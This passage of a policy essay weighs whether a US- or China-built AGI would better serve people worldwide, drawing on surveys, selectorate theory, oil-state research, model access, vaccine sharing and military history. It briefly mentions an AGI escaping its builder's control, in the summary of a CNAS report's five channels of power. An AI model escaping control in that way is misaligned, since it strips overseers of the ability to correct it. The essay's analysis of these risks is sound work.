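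The figure for confidence in government is the least reliable, because criticising the party can be dangerous. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used a method that hides individual answers. Each person sees a list of statements and reports only how many they agree with. Half of the lists include an extra statement about supporting the party, and the difference between the two averages gives the share of people who agree with it. Support for the CCP was over 90% when the researchers asked directly, but only 50–70% with this method. That would still be a majority, but an AGI loyal to the party would not represent the views of hundreds of millions of people.

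Other surveys show that people in different countries share many values. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions from around the world about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. People nearly everywhere preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer. They also tended to save the young over the old, but this preference was weaker in China than in the United States. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz (2011) found that people's basic values vary much more within countries than between them. An AGI with the average American's values would therefore suit many Americans badly and some Chinese people well.

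### Whether reflection would bring them together

These surveys record what people think now, and people might change their minds if they knew more. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The superintelligence would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. One of his aims was to remove the motive for fighting over who builds the AI, since an American team and a Chinese team that both followed the proposal would build machines with the same goal.

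The proposal would achieve much more if cultures came to agree after reflection. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes that better information could correct. If there are moral truths that anyone can discover by reasoning, careful thinkers from Beijing and Boston should also converge on them, as mathematicians do on mathematical truths. One commenter on Tomás B.'s post thought a Chinese superintelligence might become friendly to humans this way, reaching the same point as a Western one from a different start.

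Others think the starting point would still affect the result. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), argued that there are many ways to extrapolate a person's values, depending on what the person learns, in what order, and which changes count as improvements. Someone has to choose among them, and that choice reflects values too. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), thought most people would be unlikely to converge on the right moral views, even in a society that survived the arrival of advanced AI. If there are no moral truths, reflection might make each person's values more consistent without bringing them closer to anyone else's.

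Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed four decades of the World Values Survey and found that national values had grown further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression. This gives little support to optimists who expect values to converge. But it is also weak evidence about where ideal reflection would lead, because most people have not spent those decades reflecting with good information and time to think.

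Censorship can preserve disagreements about values that reflection would otherwise resolve. Suppose two societies start 10 points apart on a scale of values, with 7 points due to correctable mistakes and 3 to basic preferences. Open discussion would reduce the gap to 3. If one government banned discussion of the issues behind 4 of the 7 correctable points, the gap would only shrink to 7. Delaney's argument about moral progress concerns this freedom to revise one's values, and AI could restrict it far more than past censors did if people came to do most of their reading and thinking with its help.

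The United States has the advantage as a sponsor here as long as its citizens can choose among models with different values and criticise all of them. That advantage would shrink if one company or administration controlled the only AGI. If either government built an AI to act on the extrapolated wishes of all humanity, it would have to accept that the AI might overrule it, because those wishes might not include one-party rule in China or American leadership abroad.

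## Who would receive the benefits, at home and abroad

An AGI could stay under human control, have decent values and still enrich very few people. Its owners and their government would decide who got the money it earned and the medicines it invented. Political scientists have a theory that explains such decisions only by how many people a leader has to please, without assuming anything about the leader's kindness.

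### How many people a leader needs

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every government by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. An American president needs the support of tens of millions of voters. In China, the selectorate is arguably the CCP's 100 million or so members, but the winning coalition is probably a few hundred senior officials and generals at most.

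Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and well-paid posts, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law. Suppose a leader has $1,000 to spend, and spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. A leader who needs 10 supporters can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. A leader who needs 100 supporters can give each only $10, so they will prefer the public good. In this example, supporters prefer the public good when the leader needs more than 50 of them.

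AGI could change this calculation in two opposite ways. It might make public goods much cheaper, since a medical AI that can treat one patient can treat the next for very little. If $1,000 bought a public good worth $200 to everyone, even the leader with 10 supporters would provide it. But AGI could also replace some of the officials and soldiers whose support the leader needs. A leader who needed only four supporters could give each of them $250, and would again choose private goods.

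The size of the selectorate matters too. In the model, a supporter who helps a challenger take power can't be sure of a place in the new leader's long-term coalition. The chance of getting one is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, so it is 10% if a leader needs 10 people out of 100 and 1% if a leader needs 10 out of 1,000. When the chance is low, supporters are easy to replace and will stay loyal for smaller rewards, so the leader can keep more. By this reasoning, a party with 100 million members and a tiny inner circle is close to ideal for its leader.

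China's material record fits the theory badly. Official statistics in both countries put life expectancy at about 79 years in 2024, although American output per person was more than six times China's. Part of the explanation, according to *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, is that many public goods need a state able to plan and carry out large projects, and a large coalition does not provide that ability. Another part is that healthy, educated workers produce more for the government to tax. China's leaders had good reason to invest in their people while growth depended on them, but an AGI that did most of the work would remove that reason.

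A leader's time in office also seems to matter. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide and the larger the share of their spending that goes to private rewards. This effect is smaller than that of coalition size. But Xi has led China since 2012, and AI that made a leader impossible to remove could extend this decline for decades.

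### What oil money has done

Some governments already receive income that takes few workers to produce, such as oil revenue. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully transitioned to democracy.

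Sceptics such as Haber and Menaldo suspect that something else causes both the oil dependence and the dictatorship. For example, a badly run country might pump more oil because it has no other industry. Ross replies that oil companies avoid unstable and undemocratic countries, so those countries discover and extract less oil than they otherwise would. If he is right, simple comparisons understate oil's effect.

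Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, tested how the effect of oil and aid income on public goods depends on the size of the coalition, using data from 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Among governments facing a growing threat of revolution, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of GDP had a modest effect where the coalition was smallest, reducing public goods five years later by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It made no significant difference where the coalition was large.

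The public goods in that test were mainly freedoms, such as free speech and assembly, which help people organise against a government. Health measures did not depend as strongly on oil and aid. The research is therefore better evidence that AI income would help the CCP restrict freedom than that it would leave Chinese people poor. It is also mildly reassuring about established democracies, provided they still have large coalitions when AGI arrives.

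Some oil-rich dictators have spent generously on their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog (2023) compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were both very poor in the 1970s. By 2010 Oman had cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births to 9. Equatorial Guinea had cut its much higher rate only to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which Oman's sultan faced when he came to power during a rebellion. A government whose drones and surveillance made revolt hopeless would have less need to share its wealth to stay in power.

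AI income would differ from oil income in some ways that help citizens. Oil states can sell to foreigners even if their own people have little to spend, but American and Chinese AI companies earn much of their income from domestic customers, who need money to pay them. This would protect citizens less if AI-run firms came to trade mostly with one another. The United States and China also already produce almost everything else, so neither government will depend on AI from the start the way a new petrostate depends on oil.

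The most worrying difference from oil is that AI would not run out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their relative democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points, and by about 20 among the larger producers. If dependence on oil income had held democracy back, declining production gave these countries' citizens a second chance at it. Citizens of a state that depended on AGI income could not expect a similar decline.

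### How the two countries share income now

Official figures give neither country much to boast about.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of income after taxes and cash benefits | About 0.39 | About 0.47 |
| World Bank's Gini index | About 0.42 | About 0.36 |
| Public social spending as a share of GDP | About 20% | About 10% |
| Labour's share of income | About 54% | A little over 50% |
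| Household consumption as a share of GDP | About 68% | About 40% |

The Gini index runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The first row uses figures for the United States from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and for China from its National Bureau of Statistics. China looks clearly more unequal in these figures. They give a fairer comparison than the World Bank's figures, in which China looks more equal, because the bank measures what Chinese households consume but what American households earn. Consumption is usually more equal than income because rich people save a large part of their income. Even in the first row, though, the household surveys in both countries miss many of the richest people.

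The labour shares are harder to compare because the American figure covers only businesses outside farming, while the Chinese figure covers the whole economy. The American figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is for the third quarter of 2025 and was the lowest since records began in 1947. In both countries, nearly half of income already goes to something other than labour, mainly to owners of capital, and AGI would presumably increase that share.

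China's social spending figure is a rough total of its budget and social insurance accounts. Countries with China's income usually spend less than rich ones, but some of China's benefits are very low even for its income. In 2025 the national minimum pension for people outside the main employee scheme, mostly farmers, was 143 yuan a month, or about $20.

There is nevertheless a serious argument that China would share AGI's profits more widely. The party calls itself socialist, it has declared an end to extreme poverty, and it can make billionaires do as it says. In August 2021 Xi launched a campaign for "common prosperity", which he wanted China to largely achieve by mid-century. Within weeks Tencent had pledged 50 billion yuan to it and Alibaba 100 billion, more than any American president could get from two companies by giving a speech.

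But the campaign did little to build a system that would share wealth permanently. The government authorised trials of a wider property tax in October 2021, then postponed them five months later while the property market was in trouble. China still has no inheritance tax. Xi has also objected to generous welfare on principle. In the speech that launched the campaign, he warned against "welfarism" that supports lazy people, and said China should avoid excessive guarantees even once it was richer. This suggests he would still object if AGI made welfare easy to afford.

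Xi was presumably thinking of an economy that still needed people to work, and he might change his mind if it didn't. China has shown small signs of flexibility. In 2025 the government began paying families 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, in the hope of raising the birth rate. Chinese courts have also stopped some employers from using AI as an excuse to dismiss workers cheaply. Neither the payments nor the rulings give ordinary people a claim on the profits of AI.

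American proposals are more ambitious than American laws. In his June essay, Amodei warned that AI could produce very fast growth and extreme inequality together, and that the combination might be hard to reverse. He suggested tax breaks for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would support a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. Another option he gives is a universal capital account, which would give everyone some investments. The taxes he proposes could fall heavily on Anthropic, which makes the proposals a little more credible.

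Congress has tried both of the less familiar ideas. A federal program paid workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade up to half the difference between their old and new wages, capped at $10,000 over two years. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. In July 2025 a law created investment accounts for children, with a government deposit of $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028. At 6% a year, that deposit would grow to about $2,850 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which is too little to replace a wage.

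The same law cut spending on health care and food for the poor. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law's tax and spending changes would cost each household in the poorest tenth about $1,200 a year and give each household in the richest tenth about $13,600. A large winning coalition evidently does not guarantee equality. A majority can vote for policies that hurt the poor, and selectorate theory is about goods that everybody shares rather than redistribution.

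American policy can also change quickly in the other direction. During the pandemic, Congress sent cash to most households and temporarily expanded payments to parents. On the Census Bureau's broader measure of poverty, which counts such benefits, the child poverty rate fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, then rose to 12.4% in 2022 after the payments lapsed. China gave households much less direct help. If tens of millions of American voters lost their jobs to AI, politicians would compete to help them, and the government could send money within weeks, as it did during the pandemic. Chinese workers would have to rely on the party's goodwill or its fear of unrest.

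Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years, from a fund built on oil revenue. Politicians often fight over the amount, but none has dared to abolish it. A similar claim on AI profits would be safest if Americans established it while their work and votes still gave them influence.

The American system looks more likely than China's to spread AGI's benefits among its own people, because more of them can demand a share. China's government has more power to take the money from companies but less reason to pass it on to the public. This judgement depends on American elections continuing to matter, and it doesn't cover people in other countries.

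### The countries that belong to neither coalition

People in Nigeria or Brazil can't vote for an American president or join the CCP. In selectorate theory, neither country's leader needs their support to stay in power, so they would have to benefit in some other way. They might benefit as paying customers, as allies whom a sponsor wants to keep, or because a competing sponsor had offered them something better.

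Few countries have enough computing hardware to manage on their own. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China received 10%, and all other countries shared 18%. Per person, the United States received roughly 75 times as much as those other countries, and China received two or three times as much as they did.

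How much a foreigner gains from AI also depends on the way it reaches them.

| Form of access | Who can get it | What it costs | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Anyone with suitable hardware | Hardware, electricity and skilled staff | Nobody, once downloaded, though the developer can withhold the next version |
| Closed model used over the internet | Customers in countries the developer serves | A fee for each use or month | The developer or its government |
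| Restricted top model | Organisations the developer has approved | A contract price | The developer or its government |
| AI chips | Buyers their own and the exporting government allow | The price of the chips and a data centre | The exporting government can stop further sales |

Chinese companies have recently been more generous than American ones in supplying open-weight models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that developers have made more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the Hugging Face site, while Google's models come second with 83,000. Chinese models can be much cheaper even for people who don't run them on their own computers. When DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of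 similar ability.

Munga warns against concluding that African developers have chosen China. In Uganda, the makers of Sunflower built their multilingual model on Qwen 3 but have used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The small Gemma models cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run and can work on a phone. Developers can train them for speech as well as text, which helps people who cannot read. Singapore's national AI programme has also built versions of its South-East Asian language model on both Qwen and Gemma. Both cases suggest that the benefit comes from the published weights and that the publisher's nationality matters less.

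Nobody can take back a downloaded model, but it goes out of date. If the best models keep improving as fast as they have in 2026, a country that lost access to new releases would soon be far behind its competitors. Open weights remove the fee for using a model, but the largest expense is running it, and running a very large model for millions of people takes data centres that most poor countries don't have.

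China may share less of its AI as its models improve. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights. A month earlier, China's commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but would exempt technology that developers had already made public and simplify licences for open-source exports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps.

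The draft would give Beijing a legal way to stop a particular model from leaving the country, without ending Chinese open-weight releases. A government would be most tempted to use that power for an AGI. Giving away a model that trails the leaders wins customers from them and loses few sales, but a company with the best model in the world would give up much more by publishing it.

American labs already restrict access to their strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. In November Anthropic released its latest top model in two forms. Anyone in a supported country can pay for Fable 5.2, but only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards. There are good safety reasons for such limits, since a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Even so, hospitals in countries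 the developer does not serve cannot use its models.

A government can also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong, as the US government did in June when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. An American ally that relied on such a model to run its tax office or power grid would have had no say in the decision.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* had predicted a milder version of this in 2025. It argues that American labs and their government were moving towards closed development that would leave other governments, including allies, struggling to tell even how close the labs were to AGI. It attributes much of this to American chip controls and the failure to include China in common safety rules. The article is more convincing about the exclusion of allies than about the causes, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their best work secret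 whatever the export rules are.

The chip controls have affected many countries besides China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 allies buy advanced chips freely and limited how many most other countries could import, including India, Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

Trump has since tried to sell more AI technology abroad. Under an executive order of July 2025, the government helps American companies export complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with federal loans for some buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. These sales bring substantial computing capacity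 to countries that can pay for it, but the buyers would still need American permission to expand or replace it.

Beijing has far fewer chips to sell, because Huawei cannot make enough even for China. But it does control other supplies, such as rare earths. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports in response to American measures, and the restrictions halted production at some foreign carmakers. There is little reason to think that China would be slower than the United States to use AI exports for leverage once it had something irreplaceable to withhold.

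### Who collects the profits

A country could have access to a foreign AGI and still lose income to the country that built it. Suppose a Kenyan company replaces its staff with an American model. The wages it used to pay stayed mostly in Kenya, where the government could tax them, but the fee for the model goes to California.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose firms use AI run by a foreign multinational. The multinational charges them a tax-deductible licence fee and records its own profits elsewhere. In the simulation, corporate tax recovers almost none of this money. A levy on the digital service raises the most revenue. A tax on payments leaving the country, with the proceeds distributed to residents, does the most to reduce inequality.

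The corporate tax fails because it applies only to the profit left after a local firm pays for AI. If a firm earns 100 before paying 90 for an AI licence, a 20% tax on the remaining profit of 10 raises 2, while a 20% levy on the licence fee raises 18. If the AI company increases its fee to 100, the profit tax raises nothing and the levy raises 20. The AI company might, however, pass some of the levy on to its customers.

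More troublingly, the foreign AI company in the simulation reinvests its profits in the host country and gradually buys up local capital, so the country owns less of its own economy. The size of this effect depends on an assumed profit margin, which nobody has measured for AGI. The mechanism is the same whichever foreign country the company comes from.

Governments may struggle to impose the tax that works best. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax on large digital companies, most of them American. Canada dropped the tax two days later. A smaller or poorer country would find such pressure harder to resist. China has less reason to oppose these taxes today, since Chinese AI companies earn far less abroad, but it might also oppose them once its companies had foreign profits to protect.

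An open-weight model avoids much of this problem because its users have no licence fee to send abroad. A Kenyan company that ran one in a local data centre would pay mainly for chips, power and staff. A country in neither coalition might therefore benefit more from a good free model than from a slightly better one it had to rent.

### The precedent of COVID-19 vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States and China both had vaccines that the rest of the world urgently needed. American regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, which a German company had invented, on 11 December 2020, and Moderna's a week later. Trials had found them about 95% and 94% effective at preventing symptomatic illness. China approved Sinopharm's vaccine at the end of December and Sinovac's in February 2021. Sinopharm's was about 79% effective. Results for Sinovac's ranged from 51% among health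 workers in Brazil to 84% in Turkey, though the Brazilian trial found strong protection against severe disease.

The United States kept almost all its doses at first. By the end of April 2021 it had sent about four million to Canada and Mexico, all of them AstraZeneca's vaccine, which American regulators had not authorised. President Biden did not promise to share vaccines that were in use in the United States until 17 May, when nearly half of Americans had already had a first dose. By then China had shipped well over 100 million doses abroad while most of its own people were still waiting. It could do this partly because it had very few infections.

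But the United States eventually gave away nearly 700 million doses of Covid vaccine, mostly through COVAX, the international scheme for sharing them. China supplied more doses in total but sold most of them. Bridge, a consultancy in Beijing, counted more than 1.8 billion sold and about 330 million donated by the end of 2022. Hungary, for example, agreed to pay about €30 a dose for Sinopharm's vaccine, roughly twice what the European Union was paying Pfizer at the time.

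Getting a weaker vaccine early was often better than waiting for a stronger one. Chile began mass vaccination in February 2021, mainly with China's Sinovac vaccine, which researchers there found was about 66% effective against illness and 86% against death. Suppose a country could choose between that vaccine in February and a 95% effective American one in August. Multiplying effectiveness against illness by months of use gives 7.9 for the Chinese vaccine by the end of January 2022 and 5.7 for the American one. The American vaccine would take more than a year to catch up. This comparison ignores new variants and fading immunity. A country could also have used the Chinese vaccine first and the American one later, as many did.

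People died because of the delay. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of 2021. The United States was only one of several causes. European countries and Britain also bought more doses than they needed, and India stopped most exports when its own epidemic worsened that spring.

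Both powers also let their rivalry interfere with vaccination against Covid-19. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the American military had run a secret social media campaign to make Filipinos distrust Sinovac's vaccine when it was the main one they could get. Chinese state media spread doubts about Pfizer's. In March 2021 Paraguay's government said that intermediaries had offered it Chinese vaccines if it broke off relations with Taiwan, and Beijing denied any involvement. China never approved a foreign mRNA vaccine for general use on the mainland, so people there went without the most effective vaccines.

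A vaccine dose given to a Canadian was unavailable to an American, but an AI model can be copied using almost no resources. Sharing AGI would therefore require less sacrifice, and a sponsor might share it sooner. This difference disappears when computing power is scarce. If a country had enough chips to run ten million AI scientists and could find work for all of them at home, lending some to foreigners would again leave fewer for its own citizens.

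Since the pandemic, the United States has also dismantled much of its system for helping other countries. It closed its main aid agency, USAID, in July 2025 and left the World Health Organization in January 2026. A later president could reverse both decisions. China has not filled most of the gap, and its record with vaccines suggests that it would usually expect payment.

### What other countries ask for

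A 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. In the median country 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The United States was ahead of China, but neither had the trust of a majority. The question was about regulation, and people might answer differently if asked who would sell them AI cheaply or share its profits.

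Governments of poorer countries tend to ask for AI capacity of their own. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for AI to be accessible to all, especially in poorer countries that lack computing power, talent, data and money. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) raises a related complaint that countries outside the two powers have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Free access would not solve this problem, because a government can download a Chinese model or rent an American one without having influenced which languages it handles well or which dangers its makers tested for.

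Poorer countries have some bargaining power while several suppliers want their business. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, points out that India and the Gulf states are expanding their own technology offers alongside China's, which gives these countries more choice. If a Ugandan developer can switch from Qwen to Gemma, the companies behind both models have a reason to keep their terms reasonable. An AGI far ahead of every other would end that competition, and its sponsor could charge what it liked. For most of the world, an American and a Chinese AGI of similar quality might be better than a monopoly held by either country, as long as the race between them did not make both unsafe.

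## What a leading state could do to other countries

A country with the only AGI might build weapons that no other country could match, then take territory, replace governments or dictate terms. Transformer traces the idea of an AI race partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would irreversibly dominate the others. By 2021 a federal commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was calling for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI.

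This fear gives people outside the United States and China a reason to prefer one sponsor only if a lead in AI would give the leading country power over them, and if the two countries would use that power differently.

### From better models to military power

Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years could be decisive, and fast enough improvement in AI might shorten that to months. ChinAI quotes Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy a model's new skills in targeting or drone coordination "in weeks, not years". CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, argues more cautiously that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. It lists five ways AGI could change a country's power: economic growth, influence over information, military capability, loss of control and political effects. The first country to build AGI could end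 up weaker than before if the system escaped its control or threw its politics into disorder.

New weapons need more than a good design, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. An AGI might have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but someone would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to learn to use the swarm. Even a much cleverer army might make slow progress on the ground. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an AGI could in principle find the best route through prepared defences, but that route would still be "far from free".

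The need for factories favours China. It produces about 28% of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States produces about 17%. In 2024 Chinese factories installed roughly 295,000 industrial robots and American factories installed 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China might therefore turn a lead in AI into weapons faster than the United States could with a lead of the same length. Amodei argued in 2025 that China could take a commanding lead even if its models were only as good as American ones, partly because of its industrial base.

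Cyberattacks are the exception because software doesn't have to be made in a factory. Fearon thinks an army that could disable its enemy's communications while removing every intruder from its own could gain a great deal, at least for a short time, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides could break into each other's systems, neither could trust its own equipment, which might make both more reluctant to start a war. The damage from a cyberattack would also be temporary unless the attacker followed it with physical force.

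### How long armies take to change

Ding's main objection to the idea of a quick decisive advantage is historical. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied more than ten general-purpose technologies (those with uses across the whole economy) and found that they spread slowly. Electricity changed armies over several decades, mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics. An OpenAI paper partly agrees, noting that such technologies and long-run economic growth have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

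Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that China is slow to spread new technology, and that assessments of its rise give too much weight to inventions and too little to how widely the country uses them. His best-known example is cloud computing, which Chinese businesses have adopted at half the American rate despite having strong domestic suppliers. He finds that China also lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its armed forces and civilian industry.

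This part of his argument may be out of date. Chinese companies are reportedly adopting AI on a far larger scale than American ones, and a firm can use a chatbot without first reorganising around cloud computing.

One of Ding's readers raised the more basic objection that he barely considers AI improving itself. An AGI could plan a new factory, write its software and train its managers, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory to make better use of electricity. Ding accepts that this might make AI spread faster than earlier technologies. In reply, he cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any of its code themselves. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. They also had to change what their jobs involved, which would be much harder for a whole army.

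The experiment is weak evidence about AGI, because a system as good as skilled humans could clean up its own work. Physical work is a more lasting obstacle. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years: four for research and design, three to build factories, and three for testing and training. If AI makes research and design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls only to 6.4 years. If it also halves the other two stages, the total is 3.4 years. Even if research and design were instant, the other two stages combined would have to go more than six times faster to finish in under a year.

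A three-month lead is unlikely to be decisive outside cyberspace, but a lead of several years might be.

### Whether an economic lead would last

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two economies, one of which starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware. Imitation tends to close these gaps. But wider use also generates data that improves the AI, and people use AI more widely as it improves.

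When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if βρ > λₓλ_z, where β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and the two λs are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would change by themselves. If both gaps would shrink at 20% a year, λₓλ_z is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since βρ is 0.01, but grows if both are 0.9, since βρ is 0.81. The lead also grows if AI improves itself fast enough to make the technology gap widen on its own.

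In Sytsma's simulations, the lead faded in only about a fifth of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39–62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of those runs.

These percentages can't be read as odds, because Sytsma drew the technology gap's own growth rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made technology self-reinforcing from the start in about five in eight runs. The timing is more informative. Even with self-improving AI, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, which would give the follower time to respond.

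### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

Even with an economy 100 times larger, a state might not be able to conquer a country with nuclear weapons. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945 a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power, but today the United States cannot safely invade North Korea because North Korea might destroy an American city in response.

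AGI would remove this protection only if it could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop all of them from arriving. Suppose China had 100 launchers hidden in tunnels, on roads and at sea, and an American attack had a 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all would be only 37%. At 99.9% it would be about 90%, still leaving a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could add decoys. Missile defence might not be enough either, since a country that couldn't get its missiles through might smuggle bombs in.

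Fearon's argument is persuasive about conquest, but nuclear weapons don't prevent every kind of pressure. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more has an advantage. A leading state with AGI might win many smaller disputes that its rival did not consider worth that risk. Deterrence also doesn't remove the motive to race. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that countries may regard losing their sovereignty as the worse outcome.

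Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a little more than half of humanity lives in countries without them. The United States has promised to defend some of these countries, but most have no such protection. If Fearon is right, the United States and China are among the countries least exposed to each other's AGI. Vietnam would have much more to fear if China built it, as would Mexico if the United States did.

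### How each country has used its power

The best evidence of how either country would use such an advantage is how it has used the power it has had so far, though both might behave differently with far more power.

The Correlates of War project records cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Alastair Iain Johnston (1998) used its data and found that China got into such disputes more often between 1949 and 1992 than any other major power except the United States. The table also includes David Vine's 2021 count of American bases, the Washington Post's 2024 analysis of sanctions, and the German research institute MERICS's count of Chinese economic coercion.

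| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Militarised disputes, 1949–92 | Most of any major power | Second most |
| Mutual-defence treaties | With about 50 countries | With North Korea |
| Military bases abroad | About 750 sites | Djibouti, and use of a base in Cambodia |
| Economic pressure | Sanctions on about a third of all countries | 123 cases from 2010 to early 2022, many of them informal |
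| Claims to territory that others govern | Has demanded Greenland from Denmark | Taiwan, disputed islands and land that India governs |

China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The United States has fought several, including in Iraq, Afghanistan and, this year, Iran. Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft (2023) counted nearly 400 American military interventions between 1776 and 2019, including threats and displays of force. More than a quarter came after the Cold War, a period that makes up only about 12% of those years, so the United States intervened more often when it had no equal rival. That period is the closest we have to a test of how a dominant America behaves.

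The United States seldom kept foreign territory, but it did try to choose other countries' governments. Lindsey O'Rourke (2018) counted 64 covert and six open American attempts to do so between 1947 and 1989. Some targets were elected leaders, such as Iran's prime minister in 1953 and Guatemala's president in 1954, so being a democracy did not reliably protect a country.

China has used force mainly near its borders. M. Taylor Fravel found that of 23 territorial disputes since 1949, China offered compromises in 17 and used force in six. China offered most of these compromises when it was weak or its leaders faced unrest at home, so they are weaker evidence of restraint than they appear. As it has grown stronger, it has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea and rejected a 2016 international ruling against its claims there. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful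 means" to prevent Taiwan's independence.

These records suggest that the two countries would endanger different people. The 23 million people of Taiwan have the most to fear from a Chinese advantage, and Filipinos and Indians near the disputed borders have some reason for concern. An American advantage would be most dangerous for governments that Washington wants to remove, such as Iran's. America's many allies would expect to benefit from its lead, and most of them chose the alliance. But in January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally.

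AGI could also weaken a limit on American wars. Public anger over more than 58,000 American deaths helped to end the war in Vietnam, and an army of machines would reduce that pressure. A Chinese government would have less to fear from public anger, but it too would lose some practical reasons for caution. Tens of thousands of Chinese would die in an invasion of Taiwan today, and the government might be more willing to order one if machines did the fighting.

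### Four years with the only bomb

The United States has already had a monopoly on one revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb. It tested the first one in July 1945 and destroyed two Japanese cities the next month. The Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949.

Some Americans wanted to use those four years to stop any rival from building a bomb. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. Military planners prepared for a war in which the United States would drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. But President Truman never launched a preventive war, and in 1950 a policy review, NSC-68, rejected the idea as morally repugnant to Americans and unlikely to work.

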